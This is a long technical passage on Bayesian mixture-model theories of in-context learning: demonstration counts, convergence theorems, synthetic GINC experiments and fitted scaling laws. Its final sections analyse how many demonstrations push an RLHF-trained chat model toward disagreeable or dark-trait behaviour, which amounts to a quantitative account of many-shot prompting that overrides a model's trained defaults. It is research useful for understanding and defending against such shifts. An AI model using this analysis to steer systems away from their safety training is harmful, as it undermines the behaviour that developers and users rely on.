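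The confidence expression also grows too fast as D shrinks. It divides by D² because the proof uses a fixed maximum for the evidence in a demonstration, however similar the two tasks are. The variance of that evidence is about 2D, so it shrinks as the tasks become more similar, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given confidence grows as 1/D instead of 1/D². For the close pair, even with no penalty for the joins and with the true maximum of 0.405 nats in place of T · ln(1/c₂), the expression gives about 1,200 demonstrations where 250 are enough. Wies and colleagues prove that a finite number suffices and that it grows no faster than a polynomial in the quantities involved, but their formula predicts the number poorly.

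### Many candidate tasks

With more than two candidates, the ratio of the weight on all rivals to the weight on B is a sum with one term per rival. Each term is the rival's prior weight divided by λ, times e^(−E), where E is the evidence against that rival in nats. If a thousand tasks have equal prior weights and every demonstration provides 1 nat against each of the 999 rivals, the sum after k demonstrations is 999 · e^(−k). This is the same as for two tasks with λ = 0.001, so the count is again 10. When the evidence against every rival is equal, the number of tasks affects the count only through B's prior weight.

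When the gaps are unequal, the nearest rival takes the most demonstrations to eliminate. At average evidence, a rival with the same prior weight as the target and a D of 0.01 still holds more than 5% of their combined weight until about 295 demonstrations. This may not matter, because Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 can differ between two distributions by at most √(D/2), which is 0.07 here. If D were below 0.005, the rival's average score would already be within 0.05 of the target's, and there would be no need to eliminate it.

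Xie and colleagues build their theory around this distinction. They assume that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unseen states produces the tokens and each concept has its own probabilities for moving between states. They require the evidence within a demonstration to exceed the error from the jumps between demonstrations, a condition they call distinguishability. For every rival concept, the KL divergence summed over the tokens of one demonstration must exceed the sum of two error terms. One is for the separator, which may be more likely under the rival than under the target, and the other is for the start of the next demonstration.

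If each token provides 0.5 nats and the error terms add up to 4 nats, a ten-token demonstration has a surplus of 1 nat, while an eight-token demonstration has no surplus and fails the condition. Treating the surplus as the evidence per demonstration gives a rough estimate of the effect of length. From a prior weight of 0.001, ten demonstrations of ten tokens would be enough, as would two demonstrations of twenty tokens. The longer demonstrations use 40 tokens in total instead of 100 because there are fewer joins, so the error terms are subtracted fewer times.

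Theorem 1 of Xie and colleagues states that if the condition holds, the model's most likely answer becomes the target's most likely answer as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. The proof shows that the average evidence per demonstration against each rival converges to a positive value, so the total grows without limit and the rival's weight goes to zero. The proof does not bound how many demonstrations the average takes to converge, so it does not show how many are enough to shift the model. Wies and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to get that bound.

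The condition can fail, for example when the concepts form a continuous range and some rivals lie arbitrarily close to the target. Such rivals may keep their weight however many demonstrations are given, but two further theorems limit the extra error they cause. A rival that fails the condition has, by definition, a total divergence smaller than the error terms, so over a long demonstration it can differ from the target only slightly per token. The model's error rate then exceeds the best attainable rate by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the length of a demonstration.

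This argument works only if the small divergence does not all fall on the answer token. Theorem 2 ensures this by assuming that the divergences change smoothly as the concept varies, and at comparable rates in all directions and at all positions. Theorem 3 drops the smoothness assumption and instead gives the query a random length, so that the score averages over positions. Both theorems again take the number of demonstrations to infinity. The remaining error in their bounds depends on the length of each demonstration, and adding more demonstrations of the same length does not reduce it.

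A bound on loss can do without a gap altogether. Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, bound the average log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Their hidden variable is the meaning that a document attaches to a word, such as "foo" standing for a positive film review. In the notation of the mixture model, the argument takes one line. The mixture gives any text at least λ times the probability that B gives it, so its total log-loss exceeds B's by at most ln(1/λ), and the average excess over k demonstrations is at most

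ln(1/λ) / k.

With λ = 0.001, the total excess is at most 6.9 nats for a prompt of any length, so the average per demonstration is below 0.1 nats after 70 demonstrations. Chiang and Yogatama assume that the target task gives the correct label a probability of one, so in their case the bound applies to the loss itself. They also assume that the demonstrations are independent and their inputs follow the target's distribution.

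The bound is consistent with the crossover count because each mistake adds little loss when the two distributions are close. For the close pair, the model loses about 0.08 nats per item while it still answers like A, so by the crossover at about 85 items it has accumulated most of the 6.9 nats the bound allows. The bound does not replace the crossover count, because it covers only the average loss over all positions in the prompt. It implies that most positions have a small loss, but doesn't guarantee a small loss on one final query.

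### Instructions and opposing text

A prompt usually contains a template, meaning the instruction and its wording, as well as demonstrations. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* examines how the template affects the answer as demonstrations accumulate. It assumes a finite list of tasks, each with a positive prior weight, and a positive KL divergence between any two. Under these assumptions, its Theorem 4.3 states that, with high probability, the model's answer probability differs from the target's by at most β · e^(−αk) when the number of demonstrations k is large enough, where α and β are positive constants. The answer probabilities for two prompts that differ only in their instructions can then differ by at most twice this bound.

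The theorem holds whether the instruction is correct, missing or wrong, such as a request to subtract followed by worked additions. A single wrong instruction shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, just as a helpful one does, and the demonstrations eventually outweigh it. If it makes the odds on B twenty times worse, it lowers the log-odds by about 3 nats, and the crossover takes three more demonstrations of 1 nat each.

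The prompt's influence decays exponentially only after the crossover. Suppose λ is 0.001, each demonstration provides 1 nat of evidence for B, and one of two prompts contains a misleading instruction that removes 3 nats. With no demonstrations, the weight on B is at most 0.1% under either prompt, so the instruction makes almost no difference. With eight demonstrations, the weight is 75% without the instruction and 13% with it. With fifteen, the weights are 99.97% and 99.4%. A test that compares templates at only two or three values of k could show the influence rising or falling, depending on where those values lie relative to the crossover.

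The exception in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* is a prompt in which every demonstration has its own wrong instruction. Theorem 4.7 still bounds the template's influence, but the bound contains a constant that does not shrink as k grows, so it leaves open whether the influence persists. In the mixture model, if the wrong instructions are independent, each adds evidence against the target, and the net evidence per demonstration is D minus the average amount that an instruction takes away. If this difference is positive, the model still reaches B but needs more demonstrations, and if it is negative, further demonstrations move the model away from B. If the same wrong instruction is repeated word for word and the model treats the copies as a single choice, the instruction counts against the target only once.

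An experiment on three-digit addition agrees with this pattern. It measured how strongly the output of Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba, responded to small changes in the instruction symbols, with 1 to 50 demonstrations. When every line had the correct plus sign, the sensitivity stayed near zero. When every line had a multiplication sign but gave the sum as the answer, the sensitivity started high and fell as demonstrations were added. When each line had a wrong operator chosen at random, the sensitivity rose with the number of demonstrations. The experiment covers only one model and one task, and sensitivity to a symbol is not the same as the weight on a task, but the rise is hard to explain if the evidence simply overwhelms the template.

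Earlier text that favours A also raises the count, and it does so in proportion to its length. Theorem 2 of Wolf and colleagues considers n sentences sampled from A at the start of the context. The guaranteed length of B-like text then increases by

(β′/β) · n + (σ/β) · √(n/δ) + 1

sentences. Here β is the minimum average evidence for B in a sentence from B, β′ is the maximum average evidence for A in a sentence from A, and σ measures the spread. The log-odds explain the linear term: n sentences from A lower them by up to nβ′ on average, and each sentence from B restores at least β. The square-root term allows for samples from A that happen to be unusually strong evidence.

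Cancelling the effect of answers from one distribution may not take an equal number from the other, because KL divergence depends on its direction. In the earlier example, with divergences of 1.61 nats (B from A) and 0.64 nats (A from B), four answers from B are enough on average to cancel ten from A.

### Evidence that grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations

The tenth demonstration may provide less new evidence than the first. A simple way to describe this is to let the total evidence after k demonstrations be g · kʳ, where g is the evidence from the first demonstration and the growth exponent r is at most 1. If L is the rise in log-odds that the prior weight and the tolerance require, the count becomes

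k = (L / g)^(1/r).

With r = 1 and g = Δ, this is the exact count again. The table keeps g at 1 nat and rounds up.

| Growth exponent r | Crossover, λ = 0.001 | 95% weight on B, λ = 0.001 | 95% weight on B, λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 22 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 98 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 2,276 | 9,418 | 21,826 |

When r is 0.5, the earlier counts of 7 and 10 become 48 and 98. As r falls, the count also becomes much more sensitive to the prior weight λ and to g, the strength of the first demonstration. Making λ ten times smaller adds two or three demonstrations when r is 1, about 50 when r is 0.5 and more than 12,000 when r is 0.25. Halving g doubles the count when r is 1 and quadruples it when r is 0.5. An estimate of r from real curves is therefore more useful than a precise value of λ, and such estimates exist for pretrained models.

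Wolf and colleagues note in a footnote that the minimum gap per sentence in their theory can be relaxed to one that decays towards zero as a power of the prompt's length, and they give the argument in an appendix. If the kth demonstration provides evidence in proportion to k^(−p), with p below 1, the total after k demonstrations grows roughly as k^(1−p), so r is 1 − p.

When p = 1, the total evidence grows without limit, but only logarithmically. If it equals ln k, reaching a 95% weight on B from λ = 0.001 takes about 19,000 demonstrations. When p is greater than 1, the total approaches a finite limit and may never reach the threshold, even if the gap stays positive at every step. For example, with 1 nat from the first demonstration and p = 2, the total approaches only 1.64 nats, far below the 6.9 needed for the crossover.

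The evidence per demonstration can shrink in this way even when the model follows Bayes' rule. Suppose A is a group of people whose yes-rates lie anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of a single kind of person who says yes one time in ten. As the early riser's answers accumulate, the weight within A shifts towards its members who often say yes. A's predictions approach B's, and the evidence per demonstration falls roughly as 1/(2k), which is the boundary case. The weight on B then rises extremely slowly, but the model's yes-rate reaches the target long before B dominates, because A also comes to answer like an early riser. Slow growth in the weight on B implies a slow change in behaviour only if A continues to answer differently from B.

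### A ceiling on the total shift

In all the accounts so far, evidence builds up over the prompt, if sometimes slowly. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, analyse a mechanism that averages over the examples instead. A policy gradient is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In their setting, the prompt contains several earlier outputs for the same input, each with a numerical score, and the model has to produce a better output.

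Their proof uses a single layer of simplified attention acting on the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the network calculates its next output. They choose weights for which k scored outputs change the state by

(η/k) · the sum, over the k outputs, of score × output vector,

where η is a step size and the output vector is the network's numerical representation of the output. Because of the division by k, the change is an average, and its length cannot exceed η times the largest score times the longest vector. Kaneko and Baldwin then prove that the KL divergence between the new and the old output distribution is at most

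½ · Λ · (η · largest score · longest vector)²,

where Λ measures how sharply the output probabilities can respond to a change in the state. The number of examples does not appear.

The early riser's distribution lies 1.76 nats from the default. If such a ceiling applied to ordinary demonstrations and were 0.5 nats, the model's yes-rate would stop just below one half, however many demonstrations were added. In the mixture model the shift also has a limit, but that limit is B itself. A small prior weight means that more demonstrations are needed to get close to B, but it doesn't change the limit. Under averaging, extra demonstrations of the same kind only make the average less noisy, so the shift should be about as large after eight demonstrations as after eighty, with no S-shaped curve in between.

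It is doubtful whether the ceiling applies to demonstrations. Kaneko and Baldwin set the weights by hand to divide by k, and without that division their bound would grow with the square of k. They present the construction as proof that attention can work this way and do not claim that trained models contain these weights. Ordinary softmax attention gives the construction some support, because its weights sum to one and a single layer therefore takes an average. However, a network with many layers could convert the average back into a total if it also represents the number of examples. The theorem covers one such update and, as the paper acknowledges, does not limit the cumulative shift from repeated updates.

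The exact match with a policy gradient also requires subtracting the average score from each score. Ordinary demonstrations have no scores, or in effect equal ones, so the subtraction would make every score zero and the prompt would have no effect. Without the subtraction, equal scores produce a change towards the average output, which is closer to what demonstrations do but no longer matches the policy gradient exactly.

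Kaneko and Baldwin also varied the number of scored outputs, k, from 2 to 32 and found that the change in an output's log-probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/k. This fits averaging, in which the other examples dilute each example's contribution, but it is weak evidence against the mixture model because the outputs came from the language model's default distribution, A. Samples from A are not evidence for any B, so the mixture model predicts no growing shift from the outputs themselves.

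A fairer comparison would use unscored demonstrations from a distinct target and keep doubling their number. Even with a growth exponent r of 0.25, each doubling adds 19% to the total evidence and the log-odds keep rising, whereas under a fixed ceiling they stop. But a curve with a small r can look flat over the range an experiment covers. From a prior weight of 0.001, with g = 1 and r = 0.25, the weight on B would still be under 3% after 128 demonstrations.

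## Small models trained on known mixtures

With a pretrained model, experimenters have to estimate λ and the evidence per demonstration, D, from the model's answers, often from the same curve that the theory is supposed to explain. If they generate the training text themselves, they can choose the sources, their weights and how much they differ. They can then use the mixture model to predict how many demonstrations are needed before running the network, and a wrong prediction cannot come from a bad estimate of λ or D.

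### GINC, a synthetic training text

Xie and colleagues built such a text, called GINC, to accompany their theorems. It has about 10 million tokens in 1,000 documents, each generated by one of five equally weighted hidden Markov models. The tokens are arbitrary symbols from a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150. A demonstration is a run of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens from one of the five sources, and its last token serves as the answer. Xie and colleagues gave the trained networks prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations and counted how often a network's most likely next token matched that of the source, so a predictor that knew the source would score 100%.

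With five equal sources, λ is 0.2 and the log-odds of the right source against the other four combined start at −1.39. If each demonstration provided 1 nat of evidence against every rival, the crossover would come at 2 demonstrations, and the right source's weight would pass 95% at 5. The experiment tested the direction of the effects, not specific counts like these. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations in both transformers, the architecture of current language models, and LSTMs, an older kind of network.

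Accuracy varied widely between networks. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50, transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers scored 60%, 81% and 85%, and the LSTM scored 96%. The prompts therefore contained enough evidence for at least 96% accuracy, so the transformers' lower accuracy comes from the networks themselves. Part of the gap is probably due to undertraining. The 4-layer model had a higher loss on held-out text than the larger ones (1.50 against 1.33). When Arora and colleagues later trained GINC models with equal computation instead of an equal number of passes through the data, their 4-layer model also reached 1.33.

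The effect depended on the training text. When the network was trained on a single source, accuracy stayed flat as demonstrations were added, since there was only one source to select. In-context learning failed when the network was trained on random transitions, which included every possible pair of tokens but no distinct sources. In-context learning also failed when the demonstrations came from five sources that were not in the training text, as the mixture model predicts for a λ of zero.

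Two results do not fit the simple mixture model. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although order should not matter if each demonstration simply adds to the log-odds. In a version with 12 sources and more predictable transitions, the first few demonstrations lowered accuracy below its level with none, and it recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unnatural structure initially interferes with the transformer's predictions. Their theory includes a penalty for the joins between demonstrations, but a formula with only λ and Δ omits it and produces a curve that never falls.

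### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora and colleagues turned the mixture model into a formula that they could fit to such curves. In their list of tasks, task m has prior weight ρₘ and gives probability Pₘ to the demonstration in question. The derivation assumes that all k demonstrations are identical, so task m gives the whole prompt the probability Pₘᵏ. By Bayes' rule, its weight after the prompt is proportional to ρₘ · Pₘᵏ. Averaging the tasks' predictions with these weights gives the probability of one more demonstration of the same kind:

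p(k) = Σ ρₘ · Pₘᵏ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘ · Pₘᵏ,

where both sums run over all the tasks.

Two changes make the formula practical. A real demonstration has several tokens and may provide more or less evidence than one full Bayesian update, so Arora and colleagues replace k in the exponents with K · k, where the fitted constant K measures the efficiency of in-context learning. They also reduce the number of unknowns by grouping the wrong tasks together. With + for the target and − for the rest, the formula becomes

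p(k) = (ρ₊ · P₊^(Kk+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kk+1)) / (ρ₊ · P₊^(Kk) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kk)).

This is the weighted sum w · P₊ + (1 − w) · P₋, with log-odds of

ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + k · K · ln(P₊/P₋).

The first term is the starting log-odds, so ρ₊ is λ. The evidence per demonstration and the crossover count are therefore

Δ = K · ln(P₊/P₋)  and  k50 = ln(ρ₋/ρ₊) / Δ.

For the early riser, P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.1 and ρ₊ is 0.01. With K = 1, Δ is 2.20 nats and the crossover comes at 2.1 demonstrations. A network that extracted half the evidence would have K = 0.5 and a crossover at 4.2.

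Assuming identical demonstrations removes the variation between random prompts. Measured curves are usually averages over many prompts, each with its own crossover, and the average rises more gradually than the curve for any single prompt. A fitted Δ can therefore be lower than the evidence a typical demonstration provides.

### What the fitted curves recovered

To test the law, Arora and colleagues generated a new GINC text from five equally weighted sources and trained transformers with 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers. They measured the probability each model gave the correct last token of each successive demonstration. The one- and two-layer models showed no in-context learning, although the two-layer model's loss on held-out text (1.348) was almost as low as the three-layer model's (1.341). The averages below therefore cover only the models with at least three layers.

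The fitted prior weights were noisy but roughly uniform, like the known weights of the sources, and came closer to uniform as the demonstrations got longer. The efficiency K also rose with length, as it should if longer demonstrations provide more evidence. Some noise in the priors is expected, because a curve that starts with a weight of 0.2 on the target is already close to its crossover. The lower part of the S-shape is missing, and only the first few points can distinguish a small ρ₊ from a small P₋. Sources with unequal weights would be a harder test, because the fitted priors would have to follow the weights the experimenter chose.

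Arora and colleagues compared the law with a power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of k. They measured the typical error as a fraction of the average probability. In one test they fitted the whole curve, and in the other they fitted the first 5% of its points and predicted the rest.

| Formula | Error, whole curve fitted | Error, first 5% fitted |
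|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law, wrong tasks grouped | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Bayesian law, every probability fitted separately | 0.027 | 0.182 |

When fitted to the whole curve, the formulas are nearly indistinguishable, so a good fit is weak evidence that the network follows Bayes' rule. The Bayesian law is more accurate at predicting the rest of the curve from its start, and this was also true in a second set of models trained for equal numbers of steps. However, the advantage depends on how the wrong tasks are grouped. When every probability was fitted separately, the law had the largest error of all, because most of those probabilities have no direct counterpart in the data and the fit can set them to match noise. A different grouping gave an error of 0.060, barely better than the power law.

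The test is also narrow. The models were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, which hold at most 93 demonstrations of ten tokens plus a separator, so the first 5% is four or five demonstrations. With equal prior weights, much of the rise may already have happened by then. The test is then mainly to predict where the curve levels off and how fast, which is easier than predicting a distant crossover.

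### Fine-tuning changes more than the prior

If further training changed only the prior weights, it would move the crossover without changing the shape of the curve. For example, if a source's weight fell from 0.2 to 0.002 while Δ stayed at 1 nat, the crossover would move from 1.4 demonstrations to 6.2. If training also changes the probabilities within a source, the curve can level off at a different height, and Δ can change too. If Δ were also halved in this example, the crossover would come at 12.4 demonstrations.

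Arora and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train their GINC models to predict text from one of the five sources, then refitted the law. The amount of new text ranged from 1% to 100% of the data in five passes through the original text. Small amounts changed the prior strongly but had little effect on the per-example probabilities. The fitted prior moved abruptly to the favoured source once training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. With more training, the disfavoured sources also assigned lower probabilities to their own correct tokens. This began after about the same amount of training in models of all sizes.

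They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preferred text came from the favoured source and the rejected text from one of the other four. DPO lowered the per-example probabilities for every source, including the favoured one. This can happen because the objective depends only on how probable the preferred text is relative to the rejected one, so a model can improve its score by lowering both probabilities, as long as the rejected text's probability falls further.

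All the formulas fitted less well after further training. The Bayesian law's error on the whole curve rose from 0.028 to 0.070 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.085 after DPO. The fitted ρ and P are therefore less reliable for these models than for the original ones, so a change in a fitted prior is weaker evidence that the network itself has changed in that particular way. For DPO, a demonstration count calculated from the original Δ and a new λ would be wrong even if the mixture model held, because DPO had changed the distributions.

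### Three arithmetic tasks with an exact gap

In an October 2026 experiment, Tong and colleagues used three tasks simple enough to calculate the gap exactly. The tasks add, subtract or multiply two numbers modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Each task has a prior weight of one third, and addition is the target. A demonstration gives the correct answer with probability 0.95 and each of the 16 wrong answers with probability 0.003125.

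For the inputs 2 and 5, addition gives 7, subtraction gives 14 and multiplication gives 10. The answer 7 is 304 times as likely under addition as under subtraction, which is ln 304 = 5.72 nats of evidence. With probability 0.003125 the noise produces 14 instead, which is equally strong evidence for subtraction. The other 15 wrong answers are equally likely under both tasks and provide no evidence. The average is

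D = (0.95 − 0.003125) × 5.72 ≈ 5.41 nats,

and the same holds against multiplication. The inputs 0 and 0 give the answer 0 under all three tasks and provide nothing. By mixing the two kinds of input, Tong and colleagues could set D to any value between 0 and 5.41.

These figures predict the ideal result for a single informative demonstration. In 95% of cases the answer is correct, and the combined weight on the two wrong tasks falls from 67% to 0.7%. In 4.4% of cases the weights do not change, and in 0.6% nearly all the weight goes to a wrong task. The average combined weight on the wrong tasks is therefore 4.2%. A simulation of exact Bayesian updating on 2,000 prompts gave 4.1%.

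Tong and colleagues then trained five small two-layer transformers to infer the task from the demonstrations. The table compares their average task error with the probability that the ideal posterior assigns to the wrong tasks.

| Demonstrations | Ideal, all informative | Trained, all informative | Ideal, a quarter informative | Trained, a quarter informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 49.9% | 50.3% | 66.0% |
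| 4 | 0.03% | 18.3% | 22.1% | 55.8% |
| 16 | below 0.01% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 28.7% |
| 64 | below 0.01% | 0.3% | below 0.01% | 4.8% |

The trained transformers improved with more demonstrations, and they improved faster when a larger share of the demonstrations was informative, as the theory predicts. But they needed far more demonstrations than the ideal predictor. When all the demonstrations were informative, the ideal predictor's error was below 5% after one, while the transformers' error was still 6.3% after eight. When a quarter were informative, the ideal predictor needed between 8 and 16 demonstrations to get below 5%, and the transformers needed 64.

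In the second case, the ideal predictor needs many more demonstrations than the average evidence suggests. At an average of 1.35 nats per demonstration, three should be enough to reduce the combined weight on the wrong tasks to 5%. But only a quarter of demonstrations carry any evidence, and 32% of four-demonstration prompts contain none of them. Those prompts leave the weight on the wrong tasks at 67%, which accounts for nearly all of the 22% error. D alone is therefore a poor guide to k when a few demonstrations carry most of the evidence.

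Treating the trained models' average error as a weight gives a rough measure of how much evidence they used. When all the demonstrations were informative, the first raised the log-odds by about 0.7 nats, compared with 5.7 for an ideal predictor that gets a correct answer. After 16 demonstrations the total was about 5 nats, a sevenfold increase for sixteen times as many demonstrations. This looks like the sub-linear growth described earlier, although averaging over prompts of uneven quality can produce part of this effect. The transformers may also not have learned all three operations reliably, in which case they would miss evidence that an exact calculation would include.

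The error fell only from 0.31% to 0.28% between 32 and 64 informative demonstrations. The theorem of Tong and colleagues includes a remainder of this kind as the network's approximation error. A related experiment with the same three tasks added an instruction to the prompt and compared the models' answer probabilities directly with the ideal ones. For a familiar instruction, the largest difference for any answer averaged between 0.035 and 0.090 across the five models, and it did not decline steadily from 1 to 64 demonstrations. For instructions far from any in training, the difference was above 0.5 with either 1 or 64 demonstrations. A trained network therefore does not necessarily get closer to the ideal predictor as demonstrations are added, even though the ideal predictor becomes more certain.

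### When the demonstrations leave only one rule

In *Beyond Prediction*, another study from October 2026, Liu, Wan and Liu removed the noise altogether. They generated items with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and labelled them according to a hidden rule. Each rule has three or four conditions, such as "the first attribute is at least medium", and an item must meet all of them, any one of them, or at least a stated number, depending on the rule. Because the labels are always correct, one demonstration that contradicts a candidate rule eliminates it. The rule is identified once the demonstrations leave only one candidate, where rules that agree on every item's label count as one.

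Liu and colleagues measured how many demonstrations were needed to identify each of 48 rules by checking every candidate rule. The median ranged from 14 to 52, depending on the type of rule, and no rule identified within the available demonstrations needed more than 76. For rules that require a stated number of four conditions to be met, a median of 41,537 rival rules remained after 5 demonstrations, 660 after 12 and 4 after 30. Eliminating the last few rivals takes a disproportionate share of the demonstrations because they differ from the target rule on so few items.

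An upper bound in the paper has a familiar form. If there are R rivals, each of which disagrees with the target on at least a fraction d of items (averaged over positive and negative ones), the demonstrations identify the rule with a failure probability of at most δ once

k ≥ (ln R + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln(1 − d)).

The number of rivals replaces the prior weight, and −ln(1 − d) replaces the evidence per demonstration. With 10,000 rivals, d = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 238 demonstrations. It is conservative because it adds up every rival's chance of surviving, although a single demonstration usually eliminates many rivals at once. The count also depends more on which demonstrations are drawn than on the rule. When Liu and colleagues drew new sets for the same rules, the sample accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation.

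Predicting a label takes fewer demonstrations than identifying the rule, because the remaining candidate rules may all give the query the same label. The median number of demonstrations needed for a single query was between 7 and 21. 100 demonstrations were enough to determine the answer to 99.9% of the test queries, and 200 were enough for all of them.

The models in this study were pretrained, so the experimenters controlled the task but not the prior. They gave 100 or 200 demonstrations to four instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The models predicted 67% to 83% of the labels correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but almost never stated the rule correctly when asked. The best result was 6%, for Qwen on rules that require every condition. The models typically listed nearly all the attributes as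 relevant. Applying their stated rules to the same queries gave only 50% to 63% correct labels.

The mixture model concerns only predictions, and a network could give the right weight to a rule without being able to describe it, so the failure to state a rule is not evidence against the mixture model. The prediction errors are more of a problem, because an ideal predictor that considered exactly these rules would make almost none. Either the models gave weight to many other kinds of rule or they used the evidence inefficiently, and the experiment cannot show which.

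Further training on the same kind of problem nearly closed the gap. Liu and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to state the rule and predict labels on problems whose rule requires a set number of conditions to be met. On new rules of this type, its predictions rose from 64% to 98% correct and its stated rules from 0% to 97%. The results were similar for the two types of rule it had not trained on. The same demonstrations were therefore enough for a smaller model once its training had made such rules likely candidates. Training only on stating the rule gave 96% correct rules but reduced predictions to chance, so a model can state rules correctly without predicting labels correctly, as well as the reverse.

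### From synthetic tasks to natural text

The known mixtures have prior weights (λ) of one fifth and one third, so the starting log-odds are −1.39 and −0.69. A behaviour with a λ of 0.001 starts at −6.9. The theory is most useful for such rare behaviours, because the number of demonstrations needed is then large enough to matter. The experiments are therefore a much better test of how evidence adds up than of whether that number grows with the logarithm of 1/λ. Fine-tuning on one GINC source makes the others rare, but how rare can only be inferred from the fitted formula.

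Natural text also has no agreed list of sources, whereas GINC has five, with fixed transition probabilities and a vocabulary of at most 150 symbols. In a model trained on the internet, demonstrations also change A and B, as in the example of the farmers and teachers. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that results on GINC are not guaranteed to carry over to real models, so they also fitted the law to pretrained ones. Because the other formulas fit so well, they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

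Small models may also lack abilities that large ones have. The GINC transformers failed on sources they had not been trained on, whereas the largest models Pan and colleagues tested could handle arbitrary labels. A model that can learn a new mapping from the prompt might need fewer demonstrations than an estimate that assumes it can only select familiar behaviours.

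## Pretrained models: predicted and observed counts

Researchers have used two methods to estimate λ and the evidence per demonstration in pretrained models. In 2023, Wolf and colleagues trained a second model to behave like the target and measured its distance from the original model. Bigelow and colleagues instead estimated the unknown quantities by fitting the formula to curves of behaviour against k.

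### A fine-tuned copy as the target

Wolf and colleagues studied Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta released in 2023. Meta had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that makes a model more likely to give the answers people prefer. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on statements that express the opposite of the chat model's usual behaviour, such as disagreeable statements where the chat model is agreeable. The unmodified chat model stood in for A and the fine-tuned copy for B.

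They sampled texts of various lengths from the copy, then sampled eight-token continuations and compared the probabilities the two models gave them. At every length tested, a continuation provided on average at least about 20 nats of evidence for the copy. This is their estimate of β, the minimum average evidence per sentence. The corresponding maximum, β′, was about 30 nats, and the variance, σ², was about 50 (a standard deviation of 7 nats). For a second behaviour, opposition to immigration, β was about half as large.

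These are large amounts of evidence. A yes from the early riser provides only 2.2 nats, and 20 nats multiply the odds by nearly 500 million. In running text, every word can provide evidence, including words that reflect the copy's style and usual topics more than the behaviour being studied.

In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues tracked how the chat model changed as its prompt grew. In the mixture model, the KL divergence of the prompted model from B starts near ln(1/λ) and at first falls by about β per sentence. They fitted a straight line to the divergence over the first three sentences and divided its intercept by its rate of decline, which gave an estimated crossover of 3 sentences. They then sampled 32 responses after each sentence in each of ten prompts and classified them by hand. The behaviour shifted at a similar prompt length, and the share of default-like responses fell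 roughly along the predicted reversed S-curve.

This agreement is not very surprising, because both curves describe the same model responding to the same kind of text. One curve measures how close the model's word probabilities come to the copy's, and the other measures whether its answers resemble the copy's. If the probabilities are close, the answers will usually be similar too. A real prediction would use only quantities measured before the model's behaviour shifts.

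Wolf and colleagues give 18 to 30 as the likely range for ln(1/λ), so λ would be between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. Dividing ln(1/λ) by the directly measured β, 20 nats per sentence, predicts a crossover at 0.9 to 1.5 sentences, a third to a half of the fitted 3 sentences. To get 3 sentences from the same range of λ, β would have to be between 6 and 10 nats per sentence.

Random variation does not explain the difference. With a standard deviation of 7 nats per sentence, 95% of samples would provide the required evidence within 1.6 to 2.4 sentences, and the observed 3 is a typical length with no allowance for unlucky samples. The short continuations do not explain it either, because a whole sentence provides on average at least as much evidence as its first eight tokens. Measuring complete sentences could therefore only raise β and lower the predicted count.

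The most likely explanation is that the two experiments used different copies, so the 20 nats and the 3 sentences belong to different targets. In the direct measurement, the chat model stood in for A and had to keep its usual behaviour, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy whose text did not shift it. They prepared the copy for the second experiment differently, and its text did shift the chat model.

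There is also reason to doubt that the first copy represents a component of the chat model. The inequality that limits the total log-loss also limits the total evidence for B relative to the whole mixture to ln(1/λ) on average. At 20 nats per sentence, two sentences provide 40 nats, which already exceeds the upper end of the range for ln(1/λ). If the first copy is a component, its weight is below e^(−40), and each further sentence at the same rate lowers that limit. The model may not have a behaviour that differs enormously from its default, in which case a large β doesn't imply a small count.

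Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the copies are not true components of the chat model, but argue that a copy should resemble a component if the model's original training text contained similar material. That is plausible for the topics and opinions but less so for the exact wording, and the measured probabilities depend on the exact wording.

Under the theorem on opposing text, one sentence favouring A adds at most 3.6 sentences to the number needed for the shift, given the measured values β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50, and δ = 0.1. In the experiment, an instruction supporting the default behaviour delayed the shift by about one sentence. This is within the limit, but so is any smaller delay, so the result is only a weak test of the theorem.

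### Fitting the crossover

In a study published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, Bigelow and colleagues tested language models directly. Most of their results come from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They used five questionnaires of 1,000 statements each, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each of 25 demonstration counts k from 0 to 128, they drew 100 random sets of demonstrations, all with answers that matched the trait, and averaged the probability the model gave to the matching answer.

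They chose these questionnaires because they expected the model to show the traits rarely by default and to adopt them almost completely within 128 demonstrations. The results therefore provide little evidence about behaviours that shift more slowly or not at all.

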